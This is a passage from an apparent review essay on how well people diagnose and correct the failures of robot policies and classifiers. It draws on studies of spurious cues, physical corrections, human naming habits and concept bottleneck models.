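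The saliency maps could also mislead users. For classifiers that estimated children's bone age from X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, scoring similarity from about 0 for unrelated pictures to 1 for identical ones. Maps from classifiers that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81. Maps from those that relied on blur scored only 0.13 to 0.21, so a user would have little reason to suspect blur, even though "blurry" is an ordinary word. Maps from classifiers that relied on neither cue scored 0.46 to 0.61 on tagged pictures, so a user could easily blame a tag that had no effect.

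*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown cues, and argues more optimistically that some may be effective. A method that scores well would still need a test with people.

Unknown cues also exist in data that specialists use all the time. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image collection, have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test pictures, the accuracy of one widely used classifier fell from 76 to 49 per cent. Every model they tested lost accuracy, including some trained on billions of other pictures.

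### What an observer can see

Sometimes the cause of a failure isn't visible. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, made a simulated arm fail for reasons they controlled, then trained classifiers to identify the cause from different sensors. When the arm couldn't find an object, for example because something hid it or the light was dim, a classifier identified the cause from camera images 91 per cent of the time. When an object slipped from the gripper, the cause was a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. The best image classifier identified the cause of a slip 55 per cent of the time, and a classifier that used force measurements did so 99 per cent of the time.

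Some of this contrast follows from the design, because the simulator's images don't show weight or friction. The study included no human observers, who might do better than the classifiers, for example because they know which mug is heavy. But someone who only watches the arm doesn't have the force measurements. With images alone, six vision-language models did no better than always naming the most common cause. Four of them did better when they also received the force data as text.

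Pathak and Krishna also calculated when a robot should ask a person for help. They count the right repair as 1 retry, a wrong repair followed by the right one as 11, and a question as 3. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, acting on it averages 11 − 10p retries. They assume that a person gives the right cause 80 per cent of the time, an unhelpful answer 15 per cent and a wrong cause 5 per cent, and that the robot falls back on its own diagnosis after an unhelpful answer. Under these assumptions, asking averages 6 − 1.5p retries, so the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.59.

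The 80 per cent is an assumption, because a script played the part of the person, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose people were right only 55 per cent of the time, the rate for the best image classifier, and wrong 30 per cent. The total for asking would then be 8.5 − 1.5p, and asking would be worthwhile only if p were below 0.29. With three equally common causes, a random guess is right a third of the time, so the robot would do better to guess than to ask.

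Even researchers with complete records find it hard to assign a single cause. For *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers examined videos, the robot's plans and the simulator's record of every object, with suggestions from an AI model. Some failures involved several errors, so the reviewers needed rules for classifying them. For example, if the robot eventually grasped the object but failed to place it, they counted this as a placement failure. The researchers checked how often the reviewers agreed on a random sample of 30 failures, but agreement shows only that they applied the categories consistently. A category such as "placement" also identifies the stage at which the robot failed, not the feature of the scene that made it fail.

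People watching a robot that is still learning make other mistakes. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, analysed 816 statements by people who had observed simulated learning agents. Observers often took exploration for random behaviour and concluded that the agent wasn't learning. Others overlooked gradual improvement, or thought the agent had its priorities wrong. One wrote that the agent was "just kinda doing stuff until something works". A teacher who believes this may tell the agent to try something else just as it is making progress.

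To correct this impression, Hilpert and colleagues propose a signal that shows how much an agent has recently changed its predictions of future reward. In their simulation, it averages the absolute values of the last five prediction errors. They haven't yet tested it with people. A teacher could see from the signal that the agent is learning, but not what it is learning. A robot learning to avoid red mugs could produce the same signal as one learning to grip them.

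### When the diagnosis is right but incomplete

A person may find a real cause and still leave the policy no better overall. Li and colleagues showed this with a classifier trained to label pictures of cars as "urban" (such as a sedan) or "country" (such as a truck). In training, 95 per cent of urban cars had an urban background, and 95 per cent had an urban object, such as a fire hydrant, beside them. Country cars had country backgrounds and objects, such as cows, equally often. The classifier could therefore use the background or the object instead of the car itself.

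The researchers then corrected for one cue or both, using accurate labels. The table shows results for one method, which resamples the training pictures to break the link between a cue and the type of car. The last two columns show how many percentage points accuracy changes by when one cue is unusual.

| Cue corrected | Accuracy on the usual mix | Unusual background | Unusual object |
|---|---|---|---|
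| None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 |
| Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 |
| Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 |

Correcting for the object worked, but it made the classifier about four times as sensitive to the background. The background still predicted the right label in most of the training pictures, so the classifier could rely on it instead. Three other methods had the same effect to differing degrees. A technician who tested only the cue the user reported would conclude that the repair succeeded.

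Correcting for both cues removed most of the sensitivity, but overall accuracy fell to 71 per cent. This is probably because only about one in 400 training pictures combines a car with both an unusual background and an unusual object, which leaves little data after resampling. Li and colleagues' own method instead trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and combines the layers' predictions. Its accuracy was 96.7 per cent on the usual mix and fell by only 5.9 points when both cues were unusual, compared with 69.2 points after ordinary training. But someone still has to specify which kinds of cue to alter.

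These experiments used classifiers, but a similar trade-off in a robot policy may explain why RageVLA did better with new positions and worse with new colours and textures.

### Corrections without a stated cause

People can show an agent what they want, for example by editing its work, instead of explaining what went wrong. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, had 30 people correct AI agents on 600 writing and chart-making tasks. Participants could send messages, edit the result, change the agent's plan or revise the criteria for success. In part of the data, the researchers compared agents that learned from all these actions with agents that learned only from the messages.

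| What the agent learned from | Writing score | Chart score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.8 | 66.4 |
| Messages only | 81.9 | 68.0 |
| All actions | 84.9 | 75.6 |

Messages alone produced about a quarter of the improvement in writing and a sixth of the improvement in charts. Participants were correcting a product they could see, not diagnosing a policy. The scoring criteria also came partly from the same edits, so the scores may favour the agents that learned from those edits. Still, the results suggest that people's actions contain information that they don't put into words.

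A robot can misinterpret an action too. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied people who correct a robot by pushing its arm. In their example, a woman pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot's model includes distance from the table but not distance from people. The push also happens to lower the arm a little, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

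To avoid this, the researchers had the robot check whether the push was an efficient way to change something in its model. Let u be the person's push and u* the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The robot calculates

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. Suppose there are two, and the woman pushes 3 units sideways and 1 unit down. A push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so β̂ is 2 / (2 × (10 − 1)), or 0.11. If she had pushed 1 unit down and only 0.2 sideways, β̂ would be 25. A low value suggests that she had something else in mind.

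The robot then updates the weights θ that it gives to the features it knows:

θ′ = θ − αw(Φ_new − Φ_old)

Φ_old and Φ_new are the totals of those features along the path before and after the push, and α sets the size of the update. The factor w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the push probably concerned a known feature. Ordinary methods always set w to 1, so they learn from every push.

In a first experiment with 12 people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting. In a second experiment, also with 12 people, the new rule kept the robot's behaviour closer to what they wanted than the other rule did when the model lacked the feature. The two rules performed about equally well when the model had it. The researchers had shown participants the desired path, so the experiments tested how the robot interpreted corrections, not whether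 people chose the right corrections.

This method limits the damage from a misunderstood correction but doesn't supply the missing feature. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), stresses that the robot still doesn't learn the behaviour the person wants. The check can also fail when a push has two possible explanations. For example, pushing the arm straight down to keep it away from a hanging lamp is also the most efficient way to bring it closer to the table. β̂ is then high, and the robot confidently but wrongly learns to keep the arm closer to the table.

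## Where should human correction be expected to miss?

The people who pushed the robot's arm cared about a feature that the robot's model lacked. Conversely, a policy may use a feature that a person never mentions when explaining its failure. Research on naming, attention and expertise suggests which features people will leave out, but these are predictions, not measured results.

The closest evidence on diagnosis in people's own words comes from image recognition. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning to describe where a model failed to detect objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli in photographs. The students saw sets of 20 photographs with the model's misses marked, and wrote one description per set, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected other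 photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its usual accuracy for that object.

Three students described each set of the model's misses. Of the 136 descriptions that could be tested, 51 per cent were correct. The figure was 35 per cent for randomly selected sets, and 49 and 73 per cent for sets from two programs that group similar misses, although only the second program was clearly better than random selection. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the programs' sets.

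### Position, viewpoint and lighting

People still call a mug a mug when it is moved along the counter, lit differently or filmed by another camera. Category words are useful partly because they still apply after such changes, so people who think in these words will probably tend to leave out position, viewpoint and lighting when they diagnose a policy's failures.

In the naming experiments, speakers seldom mentioned position in one study but often did in an earlier one. Captions fit the prediction better. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, for phrases such as "left of". These appeared in 0.3 per cent of captions, compared with 3.2 per cent for the word "black" alone. A hand check suggested that only about a third of the captions with such phrases described a spatial relation visible in the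 picture.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the gap to how people normally talk. Writing that a cat is to the left of a dog implies that the cat's position matters, so "a cat and a dog" is the safer caption. People will say where a small, movable thing is relative to a large one, such as a poster above a bed, but they avoid doing this for two things of similar size unless they have a reason. By this account, an owner comparing two mugs is especially unlikely to mention where the mugs are.

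The list of causes in Peng and colleagues' study has the same gap. It contained only colour in two environments, and colour and shape in the third, VIMA. A change of location counted as "other", even though the training tasks kept locations fixed. In the simplest environment, for example, the agent always started at the top left and the goal was always at the bottom right. A policy trained this way can learn a place instead of an object, and Grant and colleagues, among others, later found that position controlled several robot policies. Peng and colleagues did warn participants that location might be the cause.

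Viewpoint should be even harder to diagnose, because people in the kitchen don't see through the robot's camera. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) illustrates that moving the camera can change a policy's actions even when the objects and the arm stay where they were. The owner would see the same mug in the same place but a different result. One policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeded in 89 per cent of ordinary runs, 67 per cent of runs with the objects rearranged and 10 per cent of runs with the camera moved. The owner can at least see a change in lighting, and its effect varies from policy to policy.

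### When the word is too broad or missing

Suppose the robot drops only mugs with thin handles. Most people use basic-level names, so a novice will probably report that it drops mugs. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that people's preference for coarse explanations suits everyday life. It is more useful to know that the cat knocked a vase off a shelf than how cracks spread through the material. But someone repairing the robot's gripper may need to know that it drops only the mugs with thin handles.

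Johnson and colleagues' results are consistent with this prediction. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a set were no more likely to be correct (60 per cent) than descriptions of all the sets that the programs had grouped (61 per cent). The researchers suspect that the programs pick out the worst examples from a larger group on which the model does well. A student might see 20 pictures of trains at stations, most of which the model missed, and write "trains at stations", even though the model detects most such trains. An owner who has seen three thin-handled mugs fall could make the same mistake. But the students weren't novices, and the study didn't separate descriptions that were too broad from those that were simply wrong.

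Other causes of failure cut across categories, like the reflection that affects a glazed mug, a steel ladle and a wet plate. People will probably blame whichever category most of the failures belong to. This prediction assumes that causes are harder to spot when they are hard to name, and in learning experiments people did take longer to find a rule when its features were hard to name. The mistake should be less likely when an ordinary adjective fits the cause, as "shiny" nearly does here, and more likely for the feature that Chen and colleagues found in π0.5, which is roughly "whatever stands where the target used to stand".

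### Absences and combinations

A policy may depend on something that is missing from the scene it is used in. If every training scene had a dark mat under the mug and the owner's counter has no mat, the policy may fail there. The owner will look for the cause among the things on the counter, and so may not think of the mat.

Several kinds of research support this prediction. The *Stage 2 Registered Report* on awareness of presence and absence explains that people can't see an absence directly, so they infer it from the belief that they would have seen the thing if it were there. Even in simple tasks, they respond more slowly to absence than to presence. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, a study of how people evaluate products, notes that they usually overlook missing information unless something draws attention to it. Kamath and colleagues also estimate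 that only about 0.1 per cent of LAION captions mention an absence.

*People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021) reports a related habit in eight experiments. People trying to improve something look for things to add and often fail to consider removing anything. Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* describes one experiment in which participants had to steady a Lego roof that rested on a single block. Each added piece cost ten cents, and the best solution was to remove the block, which 40 of the 98 participants did. The finding bears more on repair than on diagnosis, and it suggests that an owner will think of adding demonstrations before thinking of deleting misleading ones.

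Human correction may also miss failures caused by a combination of features. Lange and Kording describe human causal thinking as focused on one or a few causes and on relations between pairs of things. This suggests that if a robot fails only when the lamp is on and the mug is at the right end, people would tend to name only one of those conditions. The only evidence against this is slight. In Peng and colleagues' small pilot, two people chose too many properties.

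Combined changes do affect policies. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes and compared its success with what they would expect if the two changes did not interact. Let s₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁ and s₂ the rates with each change alone, and s₁₂ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is zero when

s₁₂ = s₁ × s₂ / s₀.

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate is 97 per cent with neither change, 60 per cent with a new viewpoint and 37 per cent with a new starting pose. If the two changes did not interact, its success rate with both would be 0.60 × 0.37 / 0.97, or 23 per cent. Across the tested pairs of changes, success was consistently lower than this rule predicts. Someone who correctly diagnosed each cause of failure separately would still overestimate the robot's success rate when both were present.

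### Striking objects that have no effect

People tend to blame whatever catches their attention. *Illusory causation* (2002) describes this tendency as robust, and its four experiments on social judgments support the idea that people perceive conspicuous information differently from the start. If the robot drops the mug when a bright toy is next to it, the owner will probably be too quick to blame the toy.

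The toy will often not be the cause of the failure. When Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects to a scene, five of the ten policies they tested succeeded almost as often as before. They didn't report this for the other five, so the owner may sometimes be right to blame the toy.

### How well the predictions hold up

Each prediction depends on a claim about people and a claim about policies. The table marks these claims separately as supported, contradicted or untested.

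| Cause of the failure | Predicted error | Claim about people | Claim about policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's position | Nobody mentions it | Supported by captions and one naming study, contradicted by another | Supported |
| Viewpoint or lighting | Nobody mentions it | Supported for noticing (people are slow to see background changes), untested for explaining | Supported for viewpoint, varies for lighting |
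| Difference finer than the basic level | Novices say "mug" | Supported | Supported for RageVLA, which did worse with new colours and textures |
| Feature that cuts across categories | People blame one category | Supported for learning rules | Supported for "whatever stands in the target's place" |
| Something missing | People blame something present | Supported | Untested |
| Combination | People name one part | Untested | Supported for one policy |
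| Striking object with no effect | People blame it | Supported for social judgments | Supported for five of ten policies |

No known experiment has tested the final step in any row by showing people a robot that fails for one of these reasons and checking whether they make the predicted error. The evidence about policies is strongest for position, but the evidence about people is conflicting. For absences, there is good evidence about people but none about robot policies.

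### One demonstration in 81 colours

If a person misdiagnoses a robot's failure, Peng and colleagues' method of copying demonstrations could vary the wrong feature. In this invented example, the robot learned from 50 demonstrations with a white mug at the left end of the counter, marked 0 cm. It drops a red mug at the 40 cm mark. The owner blames the colour and demonstrates lifting the red mug at 40 cm. A program then makes 81 copies of the demonstration, one for each colour in VIMA, changing the mug's colour in the images and keeping the movement the same.

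The copies add up to 81 colours but only one new position. Two different rules now fit all the data perfectly.

| Mug's position | Demonstrations | Rule A: reach for the mug | Rule B: reach to 0 if the mug is there, otherwise to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50 | Reaches to 0 | Reaches to 0 |
| 40 cm | 1 and its 81 copies | Reaches to 40 | Reaches to 40 |
| 20 cm | None | Reaches to 20 | Reaches to 40 and misses |

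The owner wants rule A, but nothing in the data favours it over rule B. A million copies of the data would not help, because each pairs the 40 cm position with the same movement. Three demonstrations, at 10, 20 and 30 cm, would rule out B.

The owner may not discover the mistake. After the extra training, the robot will probably lift the red mug at 40 cm, because the owner's demonstration happened to include the position that caused the failure. This success would seem to confirm that colour was the problem. The robot could also get worse at the left end, because Peng and colleagues' program continues training the policy on only the new demonstration and its copies.

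Their full method guards against this error. No change of colour would make the policy act as the owner did, so the program would make no copies. The example applies to a system that accepts the owner's stated cause without testing it.

Copying can't easily be extended to position. If the program moved the mug to 20 cm in the images and kept the old movement, it would teach the arm to miss. Viewpoint is different, because the correct movement stays the same when only the camera moves. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* trains a policy on pairs of images that show the same moment from two cameras, and penalises it for predicting different movements. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) adapts policies to new viewpoints, lighting and textures with one human demonstration per task. A single demonstration can therefore help if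 the method addresses the right property.

### Why a correct diagnosis may be rare

To diagnose a failure in words, a person has to notice the cause, have a word for it and describe it at the right level of detail. A simple model multiplies the chances:

P(correct) = P(notices) × P(has a word, having noticed) × P(chooses the right level, having both)

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Cause | Notices | Has a word | Right level | Correct diagnosis |
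|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug's colour | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| End of the counter | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Lamp's reflection in a glaze | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Camera's viewpoint | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

People find the last two causes almost equally hard to diagnose, but they need different help with each. Teaching them a perfect word for the reflection would double their chance of success, from 0.12 to 0.24. A perfect word for the viewpoint would raise their chance only from 0.08 to 0.09, whereas a warning that raised their chance of noticing it to 0.60 would raise their chance of success to 0.49.

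Correction can fail often even when each step is only moderately difficult. Three independent steps that each succeed 70 per cent of the time will all succeed only 34 per cent of the time. The students in Johnson and colleagues' study were right 35 per cent of the time with random sets of failures, but nobody measured the separate steps, so the match may be a coincidence.

The probability of passing each later step has to be estimated from people who passed the earlier steps. Suppose half of all people succeed at each of three steps with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. The average at each step is 0.6, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.22. The true share of correct diagnoses is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, which is 0.38.

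The model also leaves out rival explanations. An owner may notice the mug's position, have the word "right", and still blame the colour because red stands out more. The steps may not happen in this order either, since having a word for something can help a person notice it.

### Objections to the predictions

Most of the evidence comes from people naming objects or writing captions, not explaining failures, so it may exaggerate how often the owner of a broken mug will overlook position. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study did explain failures, but the study doesn't show which kinds of cause they missed.

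People also mention different things depending on their instructions. Kamath and colleagues gave people the same 100 photographs with one of four sets of instructions, three of them taken from existing caption collections. The table shows how many of the 100 captions written under each set of instructions contained each kind of information.

| What the instructions asked for | Position | Number of objects | Something absent | Before or after |
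|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Position and number (first version) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| Position and number (second version) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| All four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People can evidently describe absences and positions, so leaving them out is mostly a habit. But asking about one kind of information did little for the others, and even when people were asked, at most 21 captions in 100 mentioned position. When people had to write longer captions, they mainly added more of what they already tended to mention. A technician who says "tell me everything you saw" may therefore get a longer list of colours, while asking "did anything move?" could reveal the cause.

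Prompting had a similar effect in the Lego experiment. When the instructions added that removing pieces was free, 60 of 99 people removed the block, compared with 40 of 98 who weren't told this. The other 39 didn't remove it, even though the instructions had nearly given them the answer. The counterfactual demonstrations showed that comparisons also help, but whoever writes the prompt or chooses the comparison has to think of the right property first.

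Owners can also run tests, such as moving the red mug to the left. Lange and Kording emphasise that people learn about causes by intervening, and this is probably the best reason to expect people to do better than predicted. However, this test works only if the owner thinks of changing the mug's position before thinking of changing its colour.

### An experiment that would test them

An experimenter could begin with footage in which colour and position explain a robot's failure equally well. Participants would watch the robot lift a white mug on the left and drop a red one on the right, then say in their own words why it dropped the mug. Half would see the colours swapped, in case people blame red more readily than white. A strong preference for colour would then come from the participants, not the footage. If they named position as often as colour, that would be evidence against the first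 prediction.

The main part would use policies with known causes of failure, one for each row of the table of predictions and one for colour as a comparison. It could follow the method of Adebayo and colleagues, who planted cues and checked that each classifier used its cue. For a robot, the experimenter would change one property at a time and keep a policy only if it usually failed when the planted cause was present and seldom failed otherwise. Some scenes would also contain a bright object that did not affect the policy.

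The experimenter would randomly assign new participants, both novices and robot technicians, to four groups. All would see enough runs to identify the cause. The first group would get only an open question. Unlike Peng and colleagues' participants, they would not see a list of properties before answering. The second group would get a checklist that included position, lighting and missing objects, and the third would get a pair of runs that differed in one respect. The fourth would choose five tests for the robot to carry out.

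Each participant would then complete several short tasks to locate the step that failed:

- Pick out what changed between two runs (noticing).
- Describe the change so that another person could recognise it (having a word).
- State when the robot will fail. The experimenter would score this by running the policy in new scenes that fit the statement, as Johnson and colleagues did with photographs (right level).
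- Predict what the robot will do in scenes they haven't seen, a measure borrowed from *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026).

Finally, the experimenter would retrain a separate copy of the policy on each participant's own diagnosis, using the same number of demonstrations each time. Using participants' actual answers, which Peng and colleagues did not do, would show the effect of many people making the same mistake. One comparison policy would be retrained on the correct diagnosis and another on a randomly chosen one. If people's errors cluster on colour, as the predictions imply, human corrections of a position failure could be worse than random ones, because a random choice would sometimes pick position. The final tests would need new positions, since a test at the demonstrated spot would make the wrong repair look successful.

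The study would need to be much larger than most earlier ones. If each person diagnosed one policy, it would need about 170 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 35 to 50 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Comparing the seven predictions would require more people.

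## Can a better vocabulary close the gap?

People would diagnose failures more reliably if their words matched the features that control the policy. To improve the match, researchers have built policies that decide using only a list of human concepts, asked people to judge features that a program found inside a model, and taught people concepts they lack. Counterfactual demonstrations instead let a person recognise a cause they had not thought of.

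### Making the policy decide through listed concepts

A concept bottleneck model first turns the input x into values for a list of named concepts, c = g(x), then computes the output from those values alone, y = f(c). If a kitchen robot's list contains only "mug", "red" and "distance from the gripper", nothing else in the image should affect the arm. An engineer can delete a concept from the list, and a user can correct a wrong value while the model runs.

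Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents of this kind for nine Atari games. Each agent receives a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas compute relations such as distance and speed, and a decision tree uses these values to choose the action. A person can therefore read which comparisons led to a move. The agents scored about as well as ordinary deep networks, or better, in all nine games.

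In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that the agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

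To check, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle but left it in play. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary deep networks. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agent could play both versions of the game.

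In this rare case, people found the real cause, removed it and confirmed the repair. This was easier than in most cases because the cause was already on the list under a familiar name and a good player doesn't need it. The researchers also did the inspection themselves, so the result doesn't show how often other people would spot the problem.

The agents also had unusually accurate information, because a program read the objects' positions from the game's memory. When Delfosse and colleagues hid objects 5 per cent of the time and shifted positions by a few pixels, neural-network versions of the agents still learned well in every game but one. However, those errors were random, and a kitchen camera's might not be. If the lamp's reflection makes the detector misplace glazed mugs, the arm's movements will depend on the reflection, even though reflections aren't on the list of concepts.

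### How extra information leaks through

When a network learns to produce the concept values, they can carry more information than their names suggest. Researchers call this leakage. In an invented example, the only concept on a robot's list is "red", with values from 0 to 1. Mugs of both colours stand equally often at each end of the counter, and the arm has to reach for the correct end. During training, the network could learn this code:

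| Mug | Value of "red" | What a person reads | Where the arm goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, left end | 0.91 | Red | Left |
| Red, right end | 0.99 | Red | Right |
| White, left end | 0.01 | Not red | Left |
| White, right end | 0.09 | Not red | Right |

The colours are right every time, yet the arm uses the second decimal place to find the mug. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as accuracy beyond the best that the true concepts allow:

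Λ = max(A_model − A_best, 0)

The true colour does not help predict the position, so A_best is 0.5. The model is always right, so Λ is 0.5. The paper also warns that human corrections can make a leaky model less accurate. If a user corrects 0.91 to 1 for the red mug on the left, the value becomes closest to the code for "right", and the arm may reach for the wrong end.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't harm performance. Leakage can occur even when the concept values are accurate. Rounding every value to yes or no, as models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) do, would stop the leak in the example. Rounding is only a partial remedy, because ten yes-or-no values can still distinguish 1,024 situations. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box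 Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that on simple images, even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information than one might expect.

Engineers can test for leakage by scrambling the concepts. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), one kind of model showed no sign of leakage in such tests, while another leaked strongly through its continuous values. The Pong agents avoid leakage because fixed formulas compute their relations, so no network can encode extra information in them.

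### Concept explanations in a real car

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) added a bottleneck to an existing policy. Their car's planner proposes several paths, scores each by how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the best. They replaced the scoring layer with a layer that estimates concepts such as "close to cyclist" and a second layer that scores each path using only those estimates. In simulation, this changed the driving scores by less than 1 per cent.

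They then tested the car on a closed course or private lot, where the safety driver could see the estimates on a screen.

| What the car did | What the driver first thought | What the screen showed | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped near parked cars | A pick-up zone caused it | "Close to another vehicle" | The car drove on once the driver had moved it away from the parked cars |
| Stopped beside a traffic cone | The cone caused it | "Approaching stopped vehicle", with no vehicle there | The car still stopped there after they removed the cone |
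| Stopped for a cyclist | The car was reacting safely | "Close to cyclist" below 1 per cent | Backup rules stopped the car, and the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist |

In the second case, the driver blamed a conspicuous object that had no effect, an error that research on attention predicts. Removing the cone was a good test because it changed nothing else. Moving the car away from the parked cars was a weaker one because it also changed the car's position relative to everything else. With the cyclist, the driver noticed a low reading, which usefully showed that a concept was absent, and began the later tests at lower speeds.

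Kenny and colleagues also presented the three situations to 120 people online. People given the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken view than people given a generic explanation (average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46). The difference is large, but participants only had to doubt a wrong explanation, not find the right one.

The concept estimates were poor, with an average precision of 23 per cent, so when the system estimated that a concept was present, it was right about a quarter of the time. Yet the car drove almost exactly as before, although the new scoring layer used only information that had passed through those estimates. A label as broad as "close to cyclist" can hardly distinguish between two paths when one is slightly to the left of the other, so the values probably carry extra information. If so, they do control the car, as Kenny and colleagues say, but their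 names only partly describe what they represent. The researchers also acknowledge that the method can't explain why the planner detected a stopped vehicle where there was none.

### Choosing the concepts

Someone has to decide what goes on the list. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate part of this work. They call a concept decision-relevant if the agent would confuse situations that require different actions without it. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. The distance between two situations is

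D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

Their program chooses a limited number of yes-or-no concepts so that situations the concepts can't tell apart have the smallest possible total distance.

In the paper's example, four squares form a ring. Squares 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 at each step, and squares 2 and 4 give none. An agent that knows only whether its square's number is even can play perfectly by staying on odd squares and leaving even ones. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent, its total reward averages 9.5. An agent that knows only whether the number is divisible by three can't distinguish square 1 from squares 2 and 4, so it leaves square 1 when it should stay and averages 9.1.

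The researchers let the program keep a quarter of the candidate concepts in each of five tasks. When the concept values were perfect, it did better than three simpler selection methods in four of the tasks, beating the best of them by 5 to 159 per cent. It did poorly in Pong. On a standard collection of bird photographs, it picked the same 112 attributes out of 312 that people had chosen by hand, but so did a method that took the attributes that varied most.

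A feature can be relevant to an agent's decision without being a good reason for it. One of the Pong candidates is the height of the opponent's paddle. It follows the ball so closely that the program has little basis for rejecting it, and a person would still have to remove it.

The list may also be too long to read, since a quarter of the 228 Pong candidates is 57 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) reported that explanations became much less useful to people beyond 32 concepts, while existing methods used hundreds or thousands. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same study also found that defining concepts with different sets of examples can lead to inconsistent conclusions.

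No selection method can choose a concept that is missing from the candidates. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect missing concepts. They imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but a dive into the ocean shortens both, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

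To find similar contradictions in a model, they compare two listed concepts with an unlisted feature from an SAE. Let Z be the similarity between the two concepts, and S₁ and S₂ their similarities to the feature, all on a scale from −1 to 1. The three conflict when

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂).

For the traveller, Z is negative because the two distances normally change in opposite directions. Both distances shrink with depth, so S₁ and S₂ are negative and their product is positive. In 50 simulations of a flat world and 50 of a round one, the measure was significantly higher for the round world, but only when the researchers gave more weight to directions that affect the model's prediction. An engineer could infer from a high score that the list is missing a feature, but someone would still have to work out what that feature means.

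### Letting people judge what a program finds

If recognising a cause is easier than thinking of one, a program can search the model for features and people can decide which ones the model shouldn't use. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a classifier that read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the data could not separate gender from profession. Colour and position were linked in the same way in the kitchen where the white mug always stood on the left and the red one on the right.

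The researchers used SAEs to find the internal features that most affected the classifier's answers, then looked at the text that activated each one. They judged 55 of these features irrelevant to a person's profession and set them to zero, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

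| How often the answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the person's profession | 61.9% | 88.5% |
| Matched the profession that went with the person's gender in training | 87.4% | 54.0% |
| Was right when gender pointed to the wrong profession | 24.5% | 84.5% |

The last row is the share of correct answers for male nurses and female professors. They make up half of these biographies, so this share equals the first row minus the second plus 50 points. The classifier went from being wrong about three quarters of these people to being right about most of them, without anyone collecting new biographies. Removing the 55 features that most affected how well the classifier tracked gender worked no better than human judgement, and choosing those features requires knowing each person's gender.

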